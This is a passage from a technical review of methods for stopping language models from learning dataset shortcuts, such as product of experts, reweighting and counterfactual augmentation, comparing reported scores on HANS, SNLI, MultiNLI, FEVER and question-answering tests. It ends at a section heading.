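In the second dataset, the token matches the correct label only 3% of the time, so it nearly always rules out one label but doesn't indicate which of the other two is correct. The product of experts recovers 85% of the lost accuracy. Reweighting recovers only 21%, compared with 63% on the first dataset.

Reweighting does badly because the weights differ too little between examples. A calibrated bias-only model gives the excluded label a probability of 0.03 and the other two 0.485 each. In 97% of the examples, the correct label is one of those two, so the weight is 1 − 0.485 = 0.515. In the remaining 3%, the excluded label is correct and the weight is 0.97. These exceptions count less than twice as much as the other examples, which doesn't make up for their rarity. Weighting raises the excluded label's share from 3% to only 5.5%, so the main model still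 learns to rule it out. On the first dataset, the weights of 0.2 and 0.9 differ enough to reduce the indicated label's share from 80% to 47%.

The product works on each class separately, so it doesn't have this problem. Among 100 examples with the same token, 97 push the score of the excluded label down by 0.03 each and 3 push it up by 0.97 each, so the two totals, about 2.9 each, cancel. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few examples free of the bias, whereas here nearly every example contains the same partial hint. A supervisor's error could also have this form. A grader might almost never give a short essay the top mark, while length has no effect on the choice among the lower marks.

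### A second cue that shows when to trust the first

Clark and colleagues designed the third dataset to violate the independence assumption. In 80% of the examples, the token at the start of the hypothesis matches the correct label with probability 0.9, and they add a "0" at the end. In the other 20%, the starting token is random and they add a "1" at the end. The main model receives both tokens, but the bias-only model receives only the first, so it can't detect when that token is random.

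Over the whole dataset, the starting token is right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.33, or about 79%, of the examples. A calibrated bias-only model therefore gives the indicated label a probability of 0.79 and the other two 0.11 each, whatever the hypothesis ends in. When it ends in "1", the correct probability for the indicated label is 0.33. The main model can recognise these examples, so the product fits best if it cancels the bias-only model's mistake, as with the workers who used "not" regardless of the label. If the sentences gave no other evidence, the main model would have to give the indicated label 0.06 and the other two 0.47 each.

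Clark and colleagues found this cancellation in the trained model. For hypotheses ending in "1", it assigned the indicated label an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would assign 33%. The effect is milder than the 6% in the calculation, presumably because the sentences do contain evidence. A main model that is certain of the right answer gives the indicated label nearly 100% in the third of cases where the token is right and nearly 0% in the rest, which averages 33% without cancelling. Used alone, the main model is still biased against whichever label the token indicates.

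The opposite error should occur where the hypothesis ends in "0". There the token is right 90% of the time, but the bias-only model gives the indicated label a probability of only 0.79, so the main model has to make up the difference. Without other evidence, the main model fits best by giving that label a probability of 0.55. The scores suggest that this happened too. When the token followed the same pattern as in training, the main model got 85.0% right, about 6 points more than the reference model, so it must still have been using the token.

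Learned-mixin, in which the main model sets the bias-only model's weight for each input, largely solved the problem. The weight averaged 1.91 where the token was reliable and was 0.00 where it was random. In the random examples, the indicated label got an average probability of 34.5%. The weight has to exceed 1 in the reliable examples because the bias-only model is underconfident there. A weight of about 1.45 would be enough to raise its 0.79 to 0.90. With a random token, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.8%. The entropy penalty made almost no difference because the weight did not collapse to zero without it.

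This bias-only model is incomplete because it includes the cue but not the circumstances in which the cue matters. A model of the essay grader's length bias would have the same fault if the grader favoured long essays only on unfamiliar topics. It would estimate an average bonus for length across all topics, which would be too large for familiar topics and too small for unfamiliar ones. A student trained with it would mark long essays down on familiar topics, where the grader had been fair, and would keep some of the grader's preference for length on unfamiliar ones.

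The bias-only model in this experiment is also overconfident in one part of the data, although it is calibrated overall. The planted-cue experiments do not vary overall confidence, but Xiong and colleagues varied it for natural shortcuts. They divided a word-overlap model's scores by temperatures from 0.7 to 1.5, where a higher temperature makes the model less confident without changing its preferred label. As the word-overlap model became less confident, the main model's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data rose. In a separate test, the main model did worse on out-of-distribution examples as the bias-only model's calibration error grew. A bias-only model can therefore identify the right cue and still harm the main model by overstating the cue's strength.

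### Cues that become more reliable

He et al. varied the reliability of a planted cue and gave the bias-only model less precise information about it. They put "entailment and", "neutral and" or "contradiction and" in front of each hypothesis in SNLI. In training, this cue gave the correct label at a chosen rate and a random label otherwise. In the test data, it was always random. Their biased classifier was a BERT model that read the whole hypothesis, as if the researchers suspected it contained a shortcut but did not know what the shortcut was.

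They trained three main models, BERT and two older networks, with and without residual fitting. With ordinary training, a moderately reliable cue did little harm to any of the three, but accuracy dropped markedly once the rate exceeded 0.6, and at 0.9 it was about 20 points lower than without a cue. BERT lost slightly less accuracy than the other two. With residual fitting, the largest drop was about 5 points. Knowing roughly where a shortcut is can therefore be enough to prevent most of the loss, at least when the shortcut is as easy to learn as this one.

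The imprecision lowers accuracy when no cue is planted. Even then, the biased classifier got 62% of SNLI right from the hypothesis alone, probably not all of it through shortcuts. On unmodified SNLI, residual fitting lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.8% to 89.8%, and that of the other two models by 1.4 and 1.7 points.

The main model's performance can suffer much more if the bias-only model is more capable. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) trained a smaller general-purpose model on the whole task, froze it, and used it as the bias-only model. The main model always performed poorly, sometimes close to random guessing. They think the smaller model had learned far more than the bias, which led the main model to avoid valid approaches to the task. They also used bias-only models built by hand for the specific bias,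 and treated those results as an approximate upper limit.

He and colleagues also considered a best case, in which the biased classifier is certain and right on every example with a planted correct label and uniform on every other. Residual fitting then amounts to deleting the examples with planted correct labels. A model trained on the rest did better than ordinary training at every rate, but its accuracy still fell when the cue was very reliable, because few examples remained. At a rate of 0.9, about 55,000 of SNLI's 549,000 training examples are left. Even a complete bias-only model could not achieve this best case, because it uses only the cue, and a random cue that happens to be right is identical to a planted one.

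At a rate of 1, every method fails. Nothing in ordinary training favours the sentences over the cue. Residual fitting leaves the main model nothing to learn, since the biased classifier already predicts every label correctly. He et al. suggest collecting more data or adding altered examples in that case. The equivalent for the essay grader would be to pass every long essay. The marks for long essays would then contain no information about quality, however well one modelled the bias.

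If the dataset is small, the method starts to lose accuracy before that point. *Learning from others' mistakes* repeated the experiment with 20,000 MultiNLI examples and a 4-million-parameter model in place of the hypothesis-only classifier. The product of experts did better than ordinary training once the cue was right in at least 60% of the examples, but its accuracy also fell as that rate approached 100%. With 20,000 examples, a cue that is right 90% of the time leaves 2,000 counterexamples, and one that is right 99% of the time leaves 200. The small model's accuracy fell to 0% when the cue was right 90% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the test cue as random, since a model that followed a random cue would be right a third of the time. The test may therefore have been harsher than described.

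### From planted cues to natural errors

BERT, with 110 million parameters, was the largest main model in these tests of residual fitting and the product of experts. Much larger models also pick up planted cues. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They added a user's opinion to each solution. In training, this opinion was "I think this solution is incorrect" for 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones, and favourable or undecided for the rest.

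Matton and colleagues measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was about 96% when the opinions followed the training pattern, but it fell to between 56 and 58% when they made the opinions uninformative and to between 6 and 8% when they reversed the pattern, which shows that the models had learned to rely on the opinions and almost ignored the mathematics.

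Their remedy uses counterfactual edits instead of a bias-only model. At test time, they replace the opinion with each of the three possible ones and average the model's answers. This raised the figure to 68–70%, whatever opinion the input originally contained. Models trained on balanced data reached 69–79% on the reversed test. Like an exact bias-only model, the method requires knowing the cue and its possible values, but it needs no retraining.

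Matton and colleagues also tested the models before fine-tuning. When the pattern of opinions was reversed, these models ranked solutions correctly only 11% of the time, so they were already following the user's opinion. In a second task, the models classified short biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, with gender as the planted cue. The untuned models scored 76% on the reversed test, and fine-tuning lowered the score to between 27 and 38%, so most of the reliance on gender came from the planted data. An experimenter who plants a bias in the fine-tuning data therefore still doesn't know which biases the pretrained model already had. A strong student could likewise prefer long answers before it sees any weak labels.

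Natural datasets also contain several biases at once, and removing one can strengthen another. Liu and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with a product of experts and a bias-only model for word overlap. Accuracy rose from 63.8 to 71.0% on HANS, where overlap is misleading, but fell from 73.9 to 70.1% on examples where typical wording in the hypothesis is misleading. Using a bias-only model for sentence length instead lowered HANS accuracy to 59.5%. A test that randomises one planted token would not detect such side effects.

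A planted token is also easier to separate from the content than the word "not" or the length of an essay. More importantly, the labels in these experiments are correct. In the first dataset of Clark and colleagues, the token indicates the wrong label in 20% of examples, and those examples train the main model not to rely on it. A supervisor who relied on the token would have labelled those examples to match it.

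## Experiments on benchmarks with known shortcuts

Researchers don't control how often a natural shortcut agrees with the label, so they train on the natural data and test on examples where the shortcut is useless or misleading. The training labels are mostly correct, as with the planted cues. Wrong labels become a concern when researchers add new examples, because those need new labels.

### The tests and their bias-only models

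HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In some pairs the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, as in the example of the judge and the actor. In others it is an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced", where it was the doctor who danced. In the rest it is a complete clause of the premise, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Half of the pairs of each kind are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Answers of "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "not entailment".

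For HANS, Clark and colleagues' bias-only model is their linear classifier with five overlap features. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues add a feature for whether the hypothesis is a complete branch of the premise's parse tree, so their features cover all three kinds of pairs in the test.

The hard subsets of SNLI and MultiNLI contain the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and the bias-only model for these datasets also sees only the hypothesis. In FEVER, a model reads a claim and evidence from Wikipedia and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, but the claim's wording alone often predicts the answer. The bias-only model for FEVER sees only the claim, so it has to guess on the symmetric version of the test, which pairs each claim with evidence for each label.

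Clark and colleagues also used three question-answering tests:

- Adversarial SQuAD adds a sentence to each passage that closely resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. The bias-only model picks the sentence that shares the most distinctive words with the question.
- VQA-CP v2 changes how often each answer occurs. The most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. The bias-only model sees only which of 65 types a question belongs to.
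- TriviaQA-CP leaves out all training questions about people, or all about places, and tests on those. The bias-only model sees only which words belong to names and what kind of name each one is.

In every case somebody had named the shortcut first, which distinguishes these experiments from attempts to build a bias-only model without naming the bias.

### Scores on HANS

Three papers report results for BERT trained on MultiNLI with a bias-only model for word overlap. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent on HANS, then on ordinary MultiNLI data.

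| Training method | Clark and colleagues | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 62.4 / 84.2 | 61.9 / 84.5 | 63.8 / 83.5 |
| Reweighting | 69.2 / 83.5 | – | 69.2 / 84.2 |
| Debiased focal loss (γ = 2) | – | 69.3 / 84.0 | – |
| Product of experts | 67.9 / 83.0 | 66.3 / 84.2 | 71.0 / 82.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0 / 84.3 | – | – |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 66.2 / 84.0 | – | – |

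Every method beats ordinary training on HANS by 1.6 to 7.4 points and loses at most 1.3 points on MultiNLI. The best method differs between the papers, and reweighting beats the product in one but not in the other. Liu and colleagues reused the outputs of Clark and colleagues' bias-only model and applied the same product to BERT, but scored 3 points higher. Within each paper, the scores for reweighting, the focal loss and the product differ by no more than the gap between these two results for the same product.

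Random variation between training runs can produce differences this large. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8% on ordinary data. On the HANS pairs whose hypothesis rearranges the premise's words but doesn't follow from it, they scored between 5 and 55%. On the simplest of these, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", the range was 0 to 66%. Rearranged pairs without entailment make up a sixth of HANS, so a difference of 50 points on them changes the overall HANS score by about 8 points, more than any gain in the table.

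The lucky and unlucky runs seem to reach different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models, which found that the models that generalise lie in a separate basin of the loss surface from those that rely on overlap. Roughly, this means moving from one solution to the other would first increase the training loss. Training on ordinary data can therefore produce the better solution, but doesn't do so reliably.

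Results vary between runs, so a single run per method is weak evidence. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged four runs and report standard deviations of 1.9 points for ordinary training, 0.6 for the product of experts and 0.2 for the focal loss. The product's gain of 4.4 points over ordinary training is about four times the gain's standard error, so it is probably real, though four runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Debiasing might also reduce the variation between runs, but Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between BERT runs and suspected that the ensembles were adding to it.

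The main model must also be able to do the task without the shortcut. When Clark and colleagues used a recurrent network without comparable pretraining, it scored 50.6% on HANS after ordinary training and only 53.7% after product-of-experts training, which also lowered its MultiNLI score by 2.1 points.

### Residual fitting with three bias-only models

He and colleagues also tested on HANS, but report F1 scores instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of a model's "not entailment" answers that are right with the share of real non-entailments it finds. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 0, and one that always answers "not entailment" gets 66.7. The table shows BERT's F1 for non-entailment on the three kinds of HANS pairs, and its accuracy on MultiNLI.

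| Training method and bias-only model | Rearranged words | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 84.5 |
| Residual fitting, hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 84.3 |
| Residual fitting, bag of words | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 82.1 |
| Residual fitting, overlap features | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 81.7 |
| Deleting solved examples, overlap features | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

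The classifier with handcrafted overlap features helps most on two of the three kinds, as expected. On rearranged words, the hypothesis-only model helps most, although it never sees the premise and so can't detect overlap. Other groups saw no gain on HANS from a product with a hypothesis-only model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' score fell from 61.9 to 60.4%, and Liu and colleagues' stayed at 63.8%. Scores also vary most between runs on rearranged words, and He and colleagues trained twice as long with residual fitting as without it, so the bias-only model may not be the only reason for the 79.8.

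Deleting every training example that the biased classifier gets right reverses the shortcut instead of removing it. A model trained on the remaining examples predicts "not entailment" for nearly everything in HANS and gets barely half of MultiNLI right.

One of the older networks that He and colleagues trained ignores word order, so it can't tell "the judge paid the actor" from "the actor paid the judge". Residual fitting with overlap features still raised its F1 on non-entailed pairs with rearranged words from 0.5 to 27.1, while its F1 on the real entailments fell from 66.6 to 60.5. The network must have become more likely to answer "not entailment" without getting any better at distinguishing the two kinds of pairs. Scores on the misleading half of HANS therefore mean little without scores on the other half.

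### Scores where one sentence gives the answer away

The next table shows the results Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported for BERT trained with bias-only models that see only the hypothesis or only the claim. Again, the first number is for the test where the shortcut fails, and the second is for ordinary data.

| Training method | FEVER, symmetric test | SNLI, hard subset | MultiNLI, hard subset |
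|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 56.5 / 86.0 | 80.5 / 90.5 | 77.6 / 84.5 |
| Debiased focal loss | 64.0 / 83.1 | 83.0 / 89.6 | 78.9 / 84.9 |
| Product of experts | 66.3 / 86.5 | 82.2 / 90.1 | 79.2 / 84.9 |

The gain is much larger on FEVER than on the inference datasets, partly because ordinary training left more room for improvement on FEVER. Models trained the ordinary way scored about 30 points lower on the symmetric test than on ordinary FEVER data, but only 7 to 10 points lower on the hard subsets of the inference datasets.

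Debiasing lowers accuracy on ordinary data more when the main model is weaker. On SNLI, the focal loss raised the accuracy of InferSent, an older network, from 68.9 to 73.1% on the hard subset but lowered it from 84.2 to 73.5% on ordinary data. The two scores are now almost equal, so the shortcut no longer helps the model, but the model has learned little to replace it. The product of experts lowered InferSent's accuracy on ordinary data by 3.9 points and raised it on the hard subset by 4.8. The drop on ordinary data also depends on the bias-only model. When He and colleagues used the bag of words, which carries some real meaning, BERT lost 6 points on ordinary SNLI data and the network that ignores word order lost 23.

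Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve datasets that were not designed to counter SNLI's shortcuts. On ten, the product of experts improved results by about 1 point on average, and the focal loss by slightly more. Neither method improved results on the two MultiNLI tests, which share SNLI's biases. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned the debiasing strength separately for each dataset, using labelled examples from that dataset. Liu and colleagues did not tune the strength this way, and their product of experts for word overlap lowered the average over four general inference tests from 58.0 to 56.6.

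### Question answering, and tuning on the test set

For question answering, Clark and colleagues report exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA-CP and, on SQuAD, an F1 score that measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. They report no ordinary test score for VQA-CP.

| Training method | VQA-CP v2 | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA-CP, places | TriviaQA-CP, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
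| Ordinary cross-entropy | 39.2 | 42.5 / 80.6 | 41.2 / 59.3 | 39.7 / 55.3 |
| Reweighting | 40.1 | 41.6 / 80.6 | 40.1 / 59.2 | 40.0 / 55.4 |
| Product of experts | 39.9 | 47.2 / 78.6 | 44.4 / 60.0 | 40.6 / 55.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 48.7 | 42.3 / 80.4 | 41.2 / 61.6 | 41.3 / 56.1 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 52.1 | 51.8 / 75.9 | 47.8 / 57.7 | 44.4 / 54.8 |

Reweighting does about as well as any other method on HANS but helps very little here. Learned-mixin with the entropy penalty is best in every column, but Clark and colleagues tuned its penalty on the test set. They say it would be proper to tune on a separate development set with a related but different change in the data, but none of their datasets has one, so they followed earlier work and used the test set.

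The tuning matters more on some tests than on others. On VQA-CP, learned-mixin without the penalty already gains 9.5 of the 12.9 points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on tuning. On Adversarial SQuAD, it gains nothing without the penalty and 9.3 points with it. The chosen strengths range from 0.03 on HANS to 2.0 on SQuAD, so someone without test labels could hardly have guessed them. The penalty also lowers scores most on ordinary SQuAD data, by 4.7 points.

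Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also measured how much tuning on HANS would improve their own method. They tried only five values of γ in the focal loss and kept the one with the best HANS score. HANS accuracy rose from 69.3 to 72.0%, a gain as large as many of the differences between methods, while MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.0 to 82.8%.

The bias-only model can also be designed using knowledge of the test. Clark and colleagues noticed that the sentences added to SQuAD never share a pronoun or a number with the question, so they made the bias-only model ignore those words. The scores in the table come from this version. Without the adjustment, the product of experts scores 44.4 instead of 47.2, and learned-mixin with the penalty scores 48.3 instead of 51.8. Someone who knows only that models prefer sentences resembling the question should expect the lower scores.

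With a weak supervisor, there may be no trustworthy test set to tune on. In that case, the scores for the product of experts and for the focal loss at its default setting are more relevant, because neither method requires choosing a strength.

### Counterfactual augmentation

All the methods so far use only the examples already in the training data. Earlier counts found only 261 examples in MultiNLI where overlap misleads, and about half of those contain another clue. A product of experts can give such examples more influence but can't add new ones. Counterfactual augmentation adds edited examples that separate the cue from the label.

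Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, did this by swapping the subject and object of a sentence. For example, they used the MultiNLI hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" as a new premise and paired it with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The two sentences share nearly all their words, but the first does not entail the second.

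Adding 1,215 such pairs to MultiNLI raised BERT's accuracy from 28 to 73% on the HANS pairs that rearrange words without entailment, and did not change its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data. These figures come from 100 training runs without the new pairs and 15 with them, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. By itself, it would add 7.5 points to the total HANS score, about as much as the best debiasing methods add, but accuracy fell on pairs where the sentences share words and the first does entail the second.

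Adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the size of MultiNLI, was enough for perfect scores on HANS's swaps of subject and object. With 101 pairs, accuracy on these was 53%. Accuracy also improved on kinds of sentences that Min and colleagues had not added, rising from 41% to 89% on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". They conclude that BERT had already learned much of the relevant grammar in pretraining, but that training on MultiNLI did too little to make the model use it. Burns and colleagues explain weak-to-strong gains in a similar way.

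The new pairs hardly helped where pretraining had not provided the ability. Accuracy on misleading passive sentences was 13% after adding the swapped pairs, and 1% after adding passive sentences instead. Shuffling the words at random and assigning random labels did not help either, so the edits have to contain information about grammar.

Min and colleagues report that some ensemble methods score higher than theirs on HANS, with larger gains where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or one of its clauses. They don't consider the two approaches directly comparable, because they wanted to isolate the effect of the training examples. Building a bias-only model requires being able to describe the cue, whereas swapping subject and object requires knowing which edits leave the cue in place and change the answer.

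### Several biases at once

Liu and colleagues compared ensembles and augmentation on the same BERT model and many of the same tests. They built bias-only models for word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length. For augmentation, they doubled the training set, for example by swapping the premise and hypothesis or by paraphrasing the hypothesis through machine translation into German and back. The third column of numbers is the mean score, calculated from their results, on six tests for different weaknesses, including HANS and the SNLI hard subset.

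| Training method | HANS | SNLI, hard subset | Mean of six tests | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 63.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Product, word overlap | 71.0 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 82.8 |
| Product, hypothesis only | 63.8 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 83.3 |
| Product, sentence length | 59.5 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 80.9 |
| Product, all three biases | 61.5 | 71.3 | 73.7 | 81.2 |
| Reweighting, all three biases | 54.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 84.0 |
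| Three separately reweighted models, combined | 72.5 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| Exchanged premise and hypothesis | 63.5 | 71.7 | 74.8 | 83.7 |
| Paraphrased hypothesis | 66.5 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 83.7 |

Product-of-experts training against a single bias hardly changes the mean score across tests, because it raises some scores and lowers others. Training with all three bias-only models at once leaves BERT worse on HANS than ordinary training does. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did better with two, one for word overlap and one that sees only the hypothesis. This combination scored 68.0% on HANS and 78.6% on MultiNLI's hard subset, compared with 61.9% and 77.6% for ordinary training. The length model is a likely reason the three-model product did worse, since using it alone also lowers the HANS score.

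Training three main models, one for each bias, and combining their predictions at test time worked best. This triples the computation needed for each prediction, and Liu and colleagues do not report results for three ordinary BERT models combined in the same way. Combining models does not always help by itself, and in another of their experiments, combining three copies of a larger model, RoBERTa-large, lowered its HANS score from 79.6% to 77.5%.

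Augmentation slightly improved the mean score without lowering performance on MultiNLI. Most of the gain from exchanging premise and hypothesis comes from one test that consists of exchanged pairs. On HANS, paraphrasing gained 2.7 points and exchanging gained nothing. Min and colleagues' edits seem to achieve far larger gains with a few hundred examples. Targeting the shortcut apparently helps more than making a large number of general edits. Liu and colleagues found no method that improved results on every test.

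### Who labels the new examples

An edited example needs a label. The two augmentation studies obtained theirs in four ways:

1. A rule of logic settles some cases. If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, the hypothesis also contradicts the premise, so the label survives the exchange.
2. A more general rule usually holds. Min and colleagues assumed that swapping subject and object removes the entailment, but if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too.
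3. Some edits ought to leave the answer alone. A paraphrase keeps the label of the original.
4. A stronger model decides the rest. For exchanged pairs that were not contradictions, Liu and colleagues used a combination of RoBERTa-large models trained on four datasets.

Liu and colleagues had three people check 50 examples of each kind. The checkers judged the labels correct for 93% of the paraphrases, 84% of the exchanged pairs and 82% of the pairs with a synonym substituted. The wrong labels in Min and colleagues' examples did not harm accuracy on MultiNLI, but they were a small share of a few hundred examples in a dataset of hundreds of thousands.

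When the student is already the strongest model, no stronger model is available to label the edited examples. The weak supervisor is unsuitable too, because a supervisor that relies on word overlap would label the pair about the El Grecos "entailment", and the new example would teach the shortcut it was meant to correct. When an edit changes the right answer, the new label therefore has to come from a rule or from a person who knows the answer.

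Edits that don't change the correct answer require less information, because no one has to know what that answer is. Suppose the essay grader adds 5 points to every long essay. Someone pads a copy of each short essay with empty sentences, trims a copy of each long one without losing substance, and gives each copy the grader's mark for the original. If 40% of the original essays were long, then 40% of the marks in the enlarged set include the bonus, among long and short texts alike. The average bonus is 2 points at either length, so length doesn't help a student predict the marks.

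The student's marks are still about 2 points too high, which doesn't change the ranking of essays but could change who passes. If good essays are more often long, the excess is larger for them, so the student exaggerates the difference in quality. The method also fails if the student can recognise a trimmed essay, perhaps because it still covers more points than a short one usually does. And it requires a cue that one can name and edit, such as length in essays and preference data. Nobody knows what to edit when a small model makes mistakes because the questions are too hard.

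### Larger and newer models

BERT, from 2018, is the largest main model in any of the debiasing results above. Better pretraining has since produced much of the same improvement. Liu and colleagues trained several models on MultiNLI without debiasing. BERT scored 63.8% on HANS, BERT-large 70.4%, RoBERTa-base 72.0% and RoBERTa-large 80.0%. RoBERTa-base thus did slightly better on HANS than BERT did with a product of experts, and it scored 4.6 points higher on MultiNLI. Training RoBERTa-base on three more datasets raised its HANS score to 77.0%. The study did not apply debiasing to the larger models, so it doesn't show whether the gains from pretraining and debiasing add up.

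These results leave debiasing less room to improve performance on HANS, but larger models still take shortcuts, as Matton and colleagues showed in their 2026 experiments with planted opinions.

A limited search found one benchmark study of these methods from 2025 or 2026. In April 2026, Mathew trained ELECTRA-small, a very small model with 14 million parameters, on SNLI. Accuracy was 89.1% with the weighting scheme that the study calls a product of experts and 89.3% with ordinary training. The main evidence of debiasing is that "bias agreement", the share of examples on which the main model gives the same answer as a hypothesis-only model, fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

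Lower agreement is better only down to the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, because a perfect model would agree with that model on exactly the examples it gets right. Mathew gives two figures for this accuracy, 57.7% and 45.8%. The first is inconsistent with the other results if they all describe the same test set. Models that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of the examples must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 46.8%, which is more than the lower agreement reported. If the accuracy is 45.8%, the fall in agreement looks like an improvement, from 4 points above the ideal to about 1 point below it. But 45.8% is low for SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues' simple word-based classifier reached 67%, so the hypothesis-only model probably missed much of the shortcut.

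The reported weights are also doubtful. By Mathew's formula, an example on which the hypothesis-only model has a confidence of 0.38 should count 3.7 times as much as one with a confidence of 0.91, but the weights in the paper differ by a factor of 10. The comparison of debiasing strengths is labelled as simulated, so it doesn't show that the chosen strength is the best.

Mathew did not test on HANS or a hard subset. On 150 SNLI examples that combine negation with word overlap, the weighted model scored 82.7% and the ordinary model 78.9%, a difference of about six examples. Given how much McCoy and colleagues found results to vary between runs of the same method, this difference is too small to show whether the weighting helped.

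## Experiments in which the bias is not named beforehand

The benchmark experiments all targeted known shortcuts. In 2020, several groups tried to do without that knowledge. They assumed that shortcuts are simpler than the task, so a model too limited to learn the task will mostly learn the shortcuts. Its predictions can then replace those of a hand-built bias-only model. The groups limited the model by giving it few parameters, showing it few examples, training it alongside a larger model, or exaggerating what it learns first.

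### A small model that reads the whole input

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, the bias-only model is TinyBERT, with 4 million parameters, and the main model is BERT, with 110 million. Both models take both sentences as input and train on all of MultiNLI. TinyBERT almost always follows the overlap shortcut on HANS, although nobody designed it to detect overlap.

To find out why TinyBERT made mistakes, the researchers sorted by hand 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. It predicted contradiction in 46% of them, nearly always for a hypothesis with a negation, and entailment in 51%, mostly for pairs with at least five words in common. These two known shortcuts match 86% of the errors. The researchers also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often went with a prediction of contradiction. However, long sentences often share five words anyway, so the 86%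 would be more informative if compared with the same figure for the examples TinyBERT got right.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six runs.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, overlap misleads | HANS, overlap helps | MultiNLI, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9 | 0.4 | 99.8 | 46.7 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5 | 26.7 | 98.1 | 77.0 |
| BERT, product with TinyBERT | 81.4 | 56.4 | 81.1 | 76.5 |
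| BERT, product plus some cross-entropy | 83.3 | 41.4 | 94.5 | 77.6 |

On HANS as a whole, the product raises BERT's accuracy from 62.4 to 68.8%, about the same gain as with a bias-only model built for word overlap. It does less well against shortcuts found in a single sentence. It doesn't help on MultiNLI's hard subset, and it lowers the accuracy of a BERT trained on SNLI from 81.2 to 78.1% on SNLI's hard subset. On FEVER's symmetric test it gains about 5 points, half as much as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained with a model that saw only the claim.

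The researchers also replaced TinyBERT with larger models. As the bias-only model grew, BERT's accuracy on the misleading half of HANS rose up to a point, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell slowly and then steeply. With the largest bias-only model, BERT reversed the overlap shortcut, as described earlier. The paper presents this as better generalisation with lower ordinary accuracy, but BERT's accuracy over the whole of HANS was 50%, the same as guessing.

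### A large model that sees few examples

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used a bias-only model as large as the main model but trained it on less data. In a preliminary experiment, they added a token to 30% of MultiNLI's examples, and the token matched the label in 60 to 90% of those. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples where the token matched the label and almost 0% where it did not. For the bias-only model, they trained BERT on 2,000 random MultiNLI examples for three passes, then had it predict the labels of the remaining training examples.

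The next table compares this bias-only model with one built for word overlap. Each cell gives accuracy on HANS, then on MultiNLI. Ordinary training gave 61.5 on HANS and 84.5 on MultiNLI.

| Training method | Word overlap | Few examples | Few examples, with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 / 83.5 | 68.6 / 81.4 | 69.7 / 82.3 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 / 83.0 | 68.5 / 80.7 | 66.8 / 81.9 |
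| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 / 84.3 | 67.7 / 83.9 | 67.1 / 84.3 |

Annealing gradually weakens the effect of the bias-only probabilities by raising them to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 during training. When Utama and colleagues let the power fall to 0 on the Quora question pairs, the gain on the misleading test disappeared, so a main model can still pick up a shortcut late in training.

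The HANS gains are similar to those with a named bias, but the losses on MultiNLI are mostly larger. Utama and colleagues suggest this is because the limited model marks more examples as biased. The limited model's overconfidence may also contribute. They chose the number of training examples and passes so that it got 60 to 70% of unseen examples right while giving more than 90% of its predictions a confidence above 0.9. Suppose the limited model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.95, but that label is right 65% of the time. Without other evidence, the best main model then gives that label a probability of 0.05. Xiong and colleagues' calibration step would remove this effect.

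One clear advantage of leaving the bias unnamed was more consistent improvement on other inference datasets. With confidence regularisation, the limited model raised BERT's accuracy on all four that Utama and colleagues tried, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, while the word-overlap model slightly lowered it on two.

### Training a small and a large model together

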